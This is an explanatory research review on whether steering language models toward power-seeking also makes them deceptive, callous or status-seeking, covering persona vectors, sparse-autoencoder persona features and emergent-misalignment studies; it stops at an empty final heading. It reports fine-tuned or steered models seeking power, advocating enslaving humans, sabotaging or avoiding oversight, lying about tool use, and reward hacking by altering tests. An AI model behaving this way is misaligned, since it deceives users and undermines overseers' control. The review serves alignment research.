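# Does steering a language model toward power-seeking also make it deceptive and callous?

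## What the question means and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these activations and change them while the model writes. Steering means adding a well-chosen list of numbers to the activations at one layer, which can make a model flatter its user more, invent more facts, or answer in the voice of some character.

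Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep influence and control over people, resources or decisions. Steering a model toward it may only make the model seek control more strongly, but it may also change other traits. The model may begin to deceive, which means causing someone to believe what it takes to be false, by a lie or a deliberate omission. It may become callous and disregard others' suffering, or even cruel, seeking or enjoying that suffering. It may also start to seek rank, credit and admiration.

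Steering a model toward power-seeking might also make it deceptive and callous because models learn from human writing, which includes many characters and real people who lie and kill to get power, such as Shakespeare's Richard III. If a model learned its concept of power-seeking from such text, it might associate power-seeking with those traits. But power-seeking does not by definition involve lying or cruelty. A candidate for mayor and a department head who wants a larger budget both seek power, and either can do it honestly. Experiments are therefore needed to measure whether the traits occur together in a model.

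The answer affects how to monitor for dangerous systems. If power-seeking, deception and callousness occur together, training that accidentally strengthens a drive for power could also make a model deceptive, much as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly bad behavior. A monitor that looks for deception might then catch power-seeking too. If the traits don't occur together, a model could seek power while remaining truthful and pleasant, and a monitor that looks for deception or callousness would miss it.

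### Directions and how to push along them

One can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, usually thousands. A direction is a line in that space that stands for a concept or trait. Steering moves the point along this line to make the trait show up more or less in the text.

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the direction, a is the steering strength, and h' is what the next layer receives. A negative a steers the model away from the trait. Studies scale v and a differently, so a strength of 2 may be a very different push in one paper than in another.

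Most of the labor goes into finding v. A direction for a character trait goes by the name of persona vector, and a good many recent papers build theirs with a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it for sycophancy and for hallucination (the invention of facts). They began with contrasting system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. One kind encouraged the trait, and the other simply asked for ordinary helpfulness. The model answered the same questions under both. A second language model, acting as judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. Angell and colleagues kept the trait-side answers that scored at least 50 for the trait and the plain answers that scored below 50, and they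 threw out anything with a coherence score under 50. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each surviving answer and, at every layer, subtracted the mean of the plain answers from the mean of the trait answers. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the subtraction in one line:

v_l = mean a_l(Y⁺) − mean a_l(Y⁻)

Y⁺ is the set of answers written under the trait-inducing prompt, Y⁻ the set written under the contrasting prompt, and a_l the activations at layer l.

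In a toy layer with only three numbers, two power-seeking answers might have average activations of (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 6), and two ordinary answers (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1). The means are (4, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 1), so v = (3, 0, 4). The middle number in v is 0 because its average is the same in both sets. If the model has h = (2, 2, 0) partway through a new answer, steering at a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2, 2, 0) + 0.5 × (3, 0, 4) = (3.5, 2, 2), which the next layer takes as input. Subtracting the means removes what the two sets of answers share but keeps everything that differs between them on average, including differences the researcher never intended.

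So the choice of contrasting side matters, and papers choose differently. *Persona Matters* (2026) set each of seven traits against its opposite, building each vector from 20 questions and steering about halfway up the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covered 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, using five positive prompts for each and five negative prompts that called for opposite or neutral behavior. A power-seeking vector built against neutral answers will differ from one built against humble, self-effacing answers, because the second also includes the absence of humility.

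Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions without specifying beforehand what they should mean. An SAE is a smaller network that researchers train on a great many activations to rewrite each of them as a sum, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant list of numbers, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the amount of that direction present. Training rewards accurate sums and keeps nearly all the f's at zero, so each activation uses only a few of what may be tens of thousands of directions. Each such component is called a feature, or latent. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and can then steer with its direction in place of v. Unlike a persona vector, a feature does not depend on anyone's definition of a trait, but its label may fit badly.

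Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the two lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. If the deception direction in the toy layer is (0, 3, 4), its cosine with v is 16/25, or 0.64, so a push along v raises the deception reading at that layer simply because the directions overlap. If the callousness direction is (4, 0, −3), the cosine is 0 and the push does not change the callousness reading there. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even a modest value may need explaining.

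Why should a push of this kind bring a character with it? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, have a theory on which it would be quite natural. In their account a model learns a stock of concepts during pretraining, its first long round of training on text, and gives each concept more or less weight as it writes. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for a concept. Steering changes its prior odds, the weight it has before any evidence comes in, and on a logarithmic scale the two effects add:

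log odds of the concept = log prior odds + log weight of the evidence

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether a model would say a given statement. Across five domains, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. If the theory is right and the pretrained concept of a power-seeker includes lying, pushing a model toward power-seeking should make it lie more. This prediction depends mostly on the second condition. Three of the personas they tested were psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but each had its own dataset, and the equations compare a single concept with its complement. The theory therefore supplies a mechanism but leaves open whether pushing a model toward one dark trait also changes related traits.

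### The pattern in people

Those three personas come from psychology. Paulhus and Williams (2002) examined them as a group in *The Dark Triad of personality*. Machiavellianism is the manipulative personality, and the psychologist Richard Christie built its questionnaire from statements in Machiavelli's books. Narcissism combines grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and feelings of superiority. Psychopathy combines impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with low empathy and little anxiety. Ordinary people have all three traits to varying degrees, without meeting the criteria for a clinical diagnosis. In models, deception is closest to Machiavellianism, callousness to psychopathy and status concern to narcissism, though the match is loose.

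Paulhus and Williams gave 245 psychology students a standard questionnaire for each trait. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, later pooled studies published between 1951 and 2011, with 43,907 participants. Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, measured the traits again in 281 American adults. The correlations from these studies are below. A correlation of 1 would mean that two traits rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

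| Pair of traits | Paulhus and Williams | O'Boyle and colleagues (corrected) | Mahadevan and Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy and narcissism | .50 | .51 | .53 |
| Psychopathy and Machiavellianism | .31 | .59 | .48 |
| Narcissism and Machiavellianism | .25 | .30 | .20 |

O'Boyle and colleagues corrected their figures for the unreliability of questionnaires, which raises correlations, so the middle column is not strictly comparable with the other two. The same correction raises the highest of the 2002 figures from .50 to .61. The correlation between psychopathy and Machiavellianism varies the most, and Mahadevan and Jordan note that the traditional scales arguably do not separate those two traits well. Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the overlap. Paulhus and Williams called the traits "overlapping but distinct constructs", and O'Boyle and colleagues agreed, but *The Malevolent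 Side of Human Nature* (2017), another meta-analysis, questions whether they are distinct enough.

None of the three traits is power-seeking, and there is less human evidence on power-seeking itself. Mahadevan and Jordan distinguish power, the control of resources, from dominance, which is influence through coercion, and from status, which others grant freely out of respect and admiration. In their first study, wanting status correlated at .51 with narcissism, .30 with psychopathy and .19 with Machiavellianism. The correlations are lower for power itself. *Dark triad traits, study and power motives among medical students*, a survey at a German medical faculty, found that hope of power correlated at .20 with narcissism, .12 with Machiavellianism and .003 with psychopathy. *Whither dominance?*, a review of research on dominance in humans and other primates, reports a correlation of .5 between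 narcissism and general dominance, and links Machiavellianism to domineering behavior but not to leadership.

By contrast, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* that Petrov and colleagues' meta-analysis of 34 studies linked all three traits to valuing power, status and achievement, with the strongest link for narcissism. The measure combines power with success, which may explain why psychopathy was linked to it but not to the wish for power among the medical students. In people, then, wanting power seems to be more reliably associated with wanting admiration than with coldness.

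These correlations shouldn't be applied directly to models. A correlation measures whether people who score high on one trait tend to score high on another, whereas a cosine measures how similar two lists of numbers within one network are in direction. Models also learn from what people write about the power-hungry, including novels, and the traits may well be more strongly linked in that writing than they are among medical students.

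### What it would mean for the traits to move together

Co-activation means that when researchers push a model's representation of one trait, its representation of another trait moves too. In practice, the word covers several different findings, and an experiment can establish one without establishing the others.

Geometric overlap, meaning that the power-seeking and deception directions point partly the same way, is the easiest connection to establish. A researcher builds the two vectors separately and computes their cosine, without steering the model. A high cosine is informative if the overlap does not come from the prompts used to build the vectors. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because vectors for the same behavior can also differ. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from seven types of training prompt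 for the same behaviors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. A low cosine between power-seeking and deception therefore cannot show that steering along one has no effect on the other.

A different claim is that the push changes the readout of deception in later layers. To test it, a researcher adds the power-seeking vector at one layer and measures, several layers later, how far the activations lie along the deception direction. Part of any rise is the original overlap between the two directions carried forward, because each layer adds its output to its input. Any further rise can show how the later layers respond to the push, which the cosine at the starting layer can't reveal. But if the steered model also writes the text, its activations partly reflect the menacing sentences it has just produced. To avoid this, the researcher can run the model over the same finished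 text with and without the push. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used it to record the activations for a vector of altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B.

Researchers can also test behavior by steering the model toward power-seeking and giving it tasks in which it could lie, let someone come to harm, or take credit that belongs to others. Behavior is what people ultimately care about, but it is the least direct test of the claim about representations, since a model may start to lie for reasons unrelated to a deception direction. Unchanged behavior doesn't rule out a link either. Bigelow and colleagues found that behavior can flip suddenly as the steering strength passes a certain point. A push may therefore shift a readout without visibly changing behavior, even though a slightly stronger push would change it a great deal, so results at a single strength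 can mislead in either direction.

### Explanations to exclude

If a study finds that deception rises with power-seeking, the link may have been built into its materials. A prompt that tells a model to gain control by any means necessary already permits lying, and a vector built from that prompt will partly represent lying too. This built-in overlap is easy to produce by accident. Bigelow and colleagues illustrate their psychopathic persona with a statement about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants, which would fit a power-seeking persona equally well. Human questionnaires have the same problem. The standard narcissism inventory, as O'Boyle and colleagues describe it, includes items on leadership and dominance, so some of narcissism's correlation with dominance comes from the wording of the items. The Machiavellianism scale likewise overlaps with deception, because it includes an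 item on hiding one's real reasons for acting unless it is useful to reveal them.

Filtering can add more overlap. Both *Persona Matters* and *Persona Vectors in Games* used GPT-4.1-mini to decide which answers showed the trait strongly enough to keep. If such a judge relies on menace to identify power-seeking, it will discard answers that show polite power-seeking, leaving only menacing examples of the trait to build the vector from.

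Steering might also make a model deceptive or callous by damaging it more generally. In a review of earlier work, Braun notes that high steering strengths can degrade text, and that a vector's effect varies between samples and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Strong steering in any direction might also disrupt habits learned in safety training, such as refusing harmful requests, and so produce callous text for reasons unrelated to power. Researchers usually check for this with a random-vector control, steering the model with a meaningless direction of equal size. If deception rises as much under the random vector, the increase is not specific to the power-seeking direction. Random directions may be too weak a comparison, though, because many of them barely affect what a model writes. A vector for an unrelated trait, such as formality, is a stricter control.

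Coherence scores do not replace these controls. The coherence prompt that Angell and colleagues reprint allows the judge to give a deliberately mean or misleading answer a score of 100. That is sensible for measuring coherence, but a model can lose much of its safety training and still pass.

The last possible source of error is the judge model that scores the results. Suppose a steered model announces that it will control the council by spring and that its opponents will regret their votes. A judge asked to rate deception might give this a high score even if every word is sincere, because the model sounds like someone who lies. Judge prompts of the kind that Angell and colleagues used include an instruction to focus only on the named trait, but the judge may not follow it. A good way to avoid this problem for deception is to use a task with a fact to check. The model sees a number, another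 player asks for it, and the experimenter compares the reply with the number. For callousness, the experimenter can count choices that leave someone else worse off. Status concern is the hardest to measure separately from tone, since boasting is largely a matter of tone.

### What a convincing test would contain

The researcher would first derive a power-seeking direction from prompts that differ in the pursuit of control and in as little else as possible. One pair of prompts could describe two honest, considerate officials, one who wants more authority and one who is content with the authority she has. The researcher could then repeat the comparison with two dishonest officials. If both comparisons give nearly the same direction, it probably doesn't encode dishonesty.

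Deception, callousness and status concern would each need a separate readout, built from examples in which nobody seeks power, such as a child who denies breaking a vase, a bystander who walks past an accident, or a guest who brags at dinner. A single score for "evil" would not be enough, because it would rise if any one of these traits rose, and the stereotype is a claim about all of them.

The researcher would then steer the model along the power-seeking direction at several strengths, and repeat this with a few dozen random vectors and some unrelated trait vectors of equal length. The random vectors show the range of effects to expect from any disturbance. Evidence of a link would require the power-seeking vector's effect to fall well outside that range while the text is still coherent. The comparison would include both readings on fixed text and checkable behavior.

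All of this would have to hold in several models, preferably from different developers, because a link found in only one may come from how its developer trained it. Comparing the size of the effect on each trait would also help. Steering toward power should raise status concern more than callousness if models resemble the people in the surveys, but it should raise status concern, callousness and deception together if they resemble the villains in the novels.

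## Sparse-autoencoder persona features in GPT-4o and open-weight models

Emergent misalignment is a well-studied case of several bad traits appearing together in a language model. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. The training examples contained only code, so the model presumably connected insecure code with malice because of something it had learned before fine-tuning.

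*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for that connection inside GPT-4o. The researchers first tested whether training on subjects other than code also causes misalignment. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. All the copies became broadly misaligned. One that had learned to tell drivers not to worry about flickering dashboard lights also recommended illegal acts.

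### How the features were found

Wang and colleagues' main tool was a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer before the model had any chat training. They ran the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned copies on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens. For each feature i they then computed

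change in i = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

and ranked the features by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models. A feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features in turn, because a rise in a feature's activation doesn't prove that the feature causes misalignment. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, where 1 is the typical size of the layer's activations. For each feature, they chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The final list contains the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment. Subtracting them also made the misaligned models less misaligned.

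Feature #10 had the largest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks in chats. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and the feature responds especially to those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When Wang and colleagues added the feature to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, and they named the feature the "toxic persona". Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm or mockery, including sarcastic bad advice (#89), satire (#31) and sarcastic characters in fiction (#55). The last three involve fiction and narration.

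Wang and colleagues argue that feature #10 represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. On their account, GPT-4o learned many characters from its training text, some of them wicked, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other traits. In an experiment that directly supports this, adding feature #10 to the original model made it better at predicting the answers in all the bad-advice datasets and worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening a villainous character is therefore an easy way for a model to fit bad advice, even though no villain appears in the advice itself.

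If this account is right, traits that occur together in the characters people write about should also occur together in the model. The 2025 paper has some data on whether power-seeking, deception and callousness do.

### Which traits moved

Wang and colleagues also steered GPT-4o with each of the ten features on a larger set of 179 prompts, sorted by type of misbehavior. One category is power-seeking. There is no category for deception, but pretending to use tools is close. A similar test in the paper's appendix uses questions that a model could answer only with a tool it lacks, and counts a confident answer as deceptive. The closest category to callousness is harming vulnerable users, and no category measures concern for status.

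The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in seven of the categories. The last column covers eight models trained on bad advice in four fields, with either obvious or subtle errors.

| Behavior | Plain GPT-4o | Toxic persona (#10) | Satire (#31) | "What not to do" (#340) | Misc. fiction (#401) | Trained on insecure code | Trained on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0 | 68 | 78 | 61 | 0 | 33 | 59–79 |
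| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 59 | 21 | 18 | 22 | 85–92 |
| Illegal recommendations | 0 | 54 | 43 | 30 | 14 | 14 | 83–96 |
| Avoiding oversight | 1 | 31 | 40 | 24 | 33 | 13 | 6–60 |
| Pretending to use tools | 12 | 6 | 33 | 6 | 26 | 5 | 57–81 |
| Hallucinating facts | 0 | 16 | 81 | 11 | 28 | 68 | 98–100 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 61–92 |

Steering with the toxic persona feature (#10) raised both power-seeking and harm to vulnerable users. It did not make the model pretend to use tools more often, and it caused no factual errors, whereas the satire feature increased both. The toxic persona seems to be a character who is openly malicious and announces his plans rather than deceiving people.

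The other features show a similar split. Across all ten, the published scores for power-seeking correlate at .80 with those for harming vulnerable users and at −.05 with those for pretending to use tools. Feature #340 raised power-seeking to 61% and halved the rate of pretending, while #401 left power-seeking at zero and doubled the rate of pretending. Ten features are very few for a correlation. Some also steer more strongly than others, which alone would make any two kinds of misbehavior seem to rise together. That could account for much of the .80, but it would also have raised the correlation between power-seeking and pretending.

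The models fine-tuned on bad advice pretended to use tools very often, but their training had taught them to state falsehoods confidently. The model fine-tuned on insecure code had no such training. It sought power in 33% of its answers and harmed vulnerable users in 22%, yet it pretended to use tools less often than plain GPT-4o. It invented facts much more often, at 68%, but Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on any data, even harmless data, raises hallucination.

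They also remark that models trained on code are more likely to mention a desire for control than models trained on advice. The scores don't show that code models mention it more often, because the code model has the lowest power-seeking score of all the fine-tuned models. The remark may be true relative to overall misalignment, since the code model's power-seeking score is 1.65 times its overall misalignment score, compared with between about 1 and 1.2 times for the advice models.

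The directions of the ten features are only weakly similar, with a cosine of at most .34 between any two. The toxic persona has a cosine of .20 with sarcastic advice, .13 with satire and .02 with sarcasm in fiction. Yet sarcasm in fiction raised power-seeking to 70%, about as much as the toxic persona did, so two nearly perpendicular directions can produce the same behavior. Braun also found this with vectors built from different prompts.

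### Why these scores do not settle the question

All of this evidence comes from scores that treat power-seeking as a kind of malice. Wang and colleagues define misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and they explicitly exclude a mere desire for more power. The grading instructions for their main score count a desire for control if it would lead to harm or if it comes up unprompted, as when a question about dinner guests gets a reply about wanting to take over the world. They also count fantasies about killing or deceiving people. Like a persona vector for "evil", such a score combines traits that must be measured separately to answer this question.

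The separate power-seeking category may have a similar problem. One power-seeking prompt in the main set is about what the model would do as ruler of the world, so it assumes the model has power instead of testing whether the model seeks it. The grader for the main score must also count a harmful answer as evil even if the answer seems to be a joke. If the same rule applies to the larger set, dark humor may explain why the satire feature scored higher on power-seeking than the toxic persona did.

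The larger difficulty is that none of the ten features represents power-seeking. Adding feature #10 strengthens a character, and power-seeking and callousness may both rise because that character has both traits. Strengthening power-seeking alone wouldn't necessarily produce that character. Testing this requires steering one named trait and measuring the others, as later work on Dark Triad features in Llama 3.3 70B tries to do.

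Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test with deception in an appendix on reward hacking, which is cheating to get a reward without doing the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheated, for example by altering the tests that check the code. When questions required a tool it didn't have, the model gave deceptive answers 17.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a model trained on honest solutions. It also sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 22.9% for the other model. Its score for broad misalignment stayed at zero.

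Another comparison of activations revealed a deception feature that is highly active in conversations where one character lies to another. Steering with it increased deceptive answers, sabotage of oversight and hallucination, while steering with the toxic persona feature increased only sabotage and hallucination. GPT-4o therefore has a separate feature for deception, and a model can become more deceptive without adopting the toxic persona. The appendix gives no power-seeking scores for the deception feature, so steering toward deception could still increase power-seeking.

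### Other explanations for the bundle

A shared character is not the only thing that could make bad behaviors appear together. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features whose activation changes most need not be the ones that cause the behavior, so the earlier ranking may have missed some important ones. They instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a bad answer, using the formula

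contribution ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

where d is the feature's direction, a the model's activations, ā their average over many prompts, and g the gradient of the prediction error, which measures how fast the error on that answer changes as the activations change. A large positive value means that the model would have been less likely to give the answer if the feature had been at its average level.

They applied this to a broadly misaligned model that gave wrong health advice and to another that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked highest for both. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tried. They call it the "provocative" feature, and it is most active on long, angry political arguments. Flattering a user and threatening humanity have little in common as character traits, but they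 may share an extreme way of talking. If so, some of what looks like a villain's personality is style.

Misalignment also involves the weakening of features associated with a helpful assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most during fine-tuning and found several that could make a misaligned model behave well again when researchers turned them back up. If a helpful assistant's habits suppress lying, cruelty and power-seeking, weakening those habits would increase all three at once, even if the model didn't link them to one another.

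Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Wang and colleagues describe the method as subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on its good answers from those on its bad ones. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many differently trained models better behaved. This suggests that misaligned models have a good deal in common. But the same method also produced directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so finding a general direction doesn't mean that the traits can't be separated.

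### The same features in open-weight models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It improved the method by comparing two fine-tuned copies of each model, one trained on bad medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice from the same field, instead of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. This removes changes that come from the subject matter alone.

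Most of the features that shifted were unrelated to morality, but the morally relevant ones shifted in similar ways in all four models. Training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, responses to people in crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. The increase in manipulation and decrease in empathy are roughly what the stereotype would predict, although the researchers sorted the features by hand, using descriptions written mostly by other models.

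They then steered the good-advice models with 126 features they had picked for their descriptions. Of these, 25 produced misalignment while the text stayed coherent. Several have descriptions close to the traits at issue here.

| Feature | Model | Most active on | Highest misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | Gemma 3 27B | Attempts to switch the model to an "evil" mode | 62% |
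| Megalomaniacal Declarations | Gemma 2 9B | Villainous claims to power or godhood | 36% |
| Propagandistic Praise | Llama 3.1 8B | Grandiose titles and self-praise | 25% |
| Abusive Control Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gaslighting and control in relationships | 21% |
| Machiavellian Strategist | Qwen2.5 7B | Claims that the end justifies harsh or illegal means | 16% |
| Deceptive Entrapment Tactics | Gemma 2 9B | Disguises, baits and lures | 7% |

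The 62% is well above the 35% that the most misaligned fine-tuned model reached, but it comes from one feature in one model. Random features caused much less misalignment than the chosen ones. When Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that had shifted most, average misalignment was between 0.06% and 0.20% in the three models for which they report it, compared with between 2% and 5% for the chosen features. Pushing a model hard in an arbitrary direction rarely makes it malicious, so the content of the feature matters.

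Vetter and colleagues also write that most of the successful features share "the pursuit of power and control", with ethical limits treated as obstacles. This is the most direct statement in these studies that power-seeking accompanies the other harmful traits, but they base it on reading the steered answers. They report only two scores for those answers, one for agreement with human values and one for coherence. A megalomaniac speech and a cruel joke both lower the first score, so the results don't show whether the model that claimed godhood also became more willing to lie.

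### From villains in the text to traits in the model

To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by their average activation of each of 23 features. The top pages for many features were about dark fictional characters, domination and coercive control. Many came from fan sites, blogs and opinion pieces, and some were first-person accounts of abuse. The top pages for sarcasm features covered many topics and shared only a mocking tone. The developers have not published the models' training data, so the pages came from a similar public collection, and the method cannot show that any given page influenced a model.

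Fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not make any model coherently misaligned, even after a language model had edited them into the form of an assistant's answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When Gemma 3 was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes, misalignment reached 10.4% with coherent text, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. So the villainous content contributes, but the models also needed to see it as an assistant's reply or in a language model's phrasing. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. The failure of the human-written pages is therefore weak evidence about pretraining, where such characters would have formed over far more text.

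The villain explanation is plausible as an account of where the models got their wicked characters. But a list of the pages that most activate a feature can't show whether power-seeking, cruelty and deceit share a representation, because separate features can respond to the same pages. A story about a usurper who lies to the king and then poisons him would rank near the top for a domination feature and also for a separate deceit feature.

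Gemma 2 has a feature for megalomaniac declarations and another for deceptive entrapment, at the same layer, and the two behave quite differently. Vetter and colleagues subtracted each from the models that they had trained on bad advice:

| Gemma 2 9B trained on | No steering | Megalomania subtracted | Entrapment subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 27.5% | 0.4% | 28.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 16.7% | 0.4% | 14.2% |
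| Bad security advice | 18.8% | 0.8% | 15.4% |

Subtracting the grandiose power-seeking feature almost eliminated the misalignment, while subtracting the entrapment feature hardly changed it. If power-seeking and deceit had a single representation, the two effects should have been similar. The comparison is imperfect because the entrapment feature covers only a narrow kind of deceit, and the scoring may be more sensitive to villainous speeches than to lies.

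Separate features also do not prove that the traits are independent. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 has about 131,000 features, enough to represent many similar malicious traits separately, and later layers could still connect them. Vetter and colleagues did not report whether adding the megalomania feature raised the readout of entrapment in those layers.

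## Persona vectors for evil and related traits

Among the traits for which researchers have built persona vectors, "evil" is the closest to the fictional villain. Steering a model toward it reverses the test, because researchers amplify malice and check whether power-seeking and deceit increase too.

### What the word "evil" already includes

Chen and colleagues built an evil vector in 2025, and later studies have kept much the same definition of evil. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines it as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, or to make them suffer, out of malice. A longer version, used to generate example stories, adds using deception and cruelty as tools and taking satisfaction in human pain. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) defines evil as pursuing "harmful, deceptive,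 or malicious outcomes" when there is an opportunity.

The prompts that define the evil trait include deceit and cruelty, so a model that becomes more manipulative under an evil vector is only showing the behavior they describe.

None of these definitions mentions seeking power, so finding it under an evil vector would be more informative than if they did. The examples are less free of power-seeking, though. In one dialogue that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to show a model how an evil character talks, the character advises saving a colleague's secret to frighten the colleague or make them feel guilty later, which is a way of gaining control over someone.

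Their harmless character is a natural helper devoted to human wellbeing, so part of the vector may also represent the loss of kindness.

### An evil vector from early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues wanted to know when such vectors form. They used OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its pretraining, and examined 17 of them. A model at this stage can't follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a man named Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model complete sentences about him, such as what he would do with a neighbor's lost wallet. They filtered the completions and subtracted the averages as usual, then steered with

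h' = h + c·m·v/|v|

where m is the typical length of the activations at that layer. For evil they set c to 0.5, so the push was half as long as the activations themselves.

A usable evil vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of about 6 trillion tokens. Its cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, yet it could steer the finished chat model. Later training weakened the effect, mostly at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a second model, Apertus 8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

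Random vectors of the same length did not make the text more evil, and neither did vectors computed from the same completions with shuffled labels. Across the four traits, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. The malice therefore comes from the vector's direction, not its length. It must also come from ordinary text, since the model had not yet had any safety training. This fits the earlier finding that villain features respond to stories and web pages about domineering characters.

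The steered samples in this table show what else appeared alongside malice. The last two are from a very early snapshot, taken 0.34% of the way through pretraining.

| Situation | Steered text | Evil score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw in a system | He is one button away from absolute power | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| Alex wants revenge | He tortures and kills for fun, for "pleasure, power" | 94.8 | 88.7 |
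| A colleague leaves confidential files open | Alex suggests logging in as the colleague | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Someone considers how to treat people who are different | He thinks about manipulating them and enjoys power over others | 81.6 | 38.5 |
| Alex advises on influencing people secretly | "Kill them", then an unrelated shooting | 90.9 | 18.8 |
| Alex finds a security vulnerability | He raises an army and takes over the world's economy | 64.9 | 72.0 |
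| Alex has business competitors | He kills them | 89.5 | 61.6 |

Power comes up in four of the seven, and the text is reasonably coherent in three of those. The security example is the strongest evidence because the unsteered model, given the same opening, wrote about protecting oneself. So steering toward malice can also produce a wish for control, which the definition doesn't include.

How often this happens is unknown, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose these samples as illustrations and did not count mentions of power. On the sentences about Alex, steering the fully pretrained model raised the average evil score from 1.5 by only 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5, so most completions must have stayed close to harmless. Several of the situations also bring power to mind. A model that continues a story about a schemer isn't deceiving anyone, so the samples can show which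 ideas go together in its writing but not whether it would lie to a user.

### Different kinds of evil

The same study has better evidence on whether evil is a single trait. The psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm in service of an ideal, and sadism. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model sort evil completions into these four types. Sadism is cruelty in the strict sense, and threatened ego is the closest of the four to concern for status. Harm as a means to an end would cover the ruthless pursuit of power, but it would also cover crimes unrelated to power, such as robbery.

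Sadism became more common early in pretraining, while threatened ego and idealism stayed rare. The mix of types also depended on whether the researchers built the vector from descriptions of Alex, short dialogues or stories. Harm as a means was the most common type with all three vectors, but the description vector produced more threatened ego, and the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector brought out sadism instead. The sorting is only roughly reliable, since the check against human labels included just two cases of threatened ego.

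The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, though each could make the model more evil on the others' test questions. Two teams could therefore each build an evil vector, confirm that it works, and still disagree about whether making a model malicious also makes it vain or cruel.

### A survey of 53 traits

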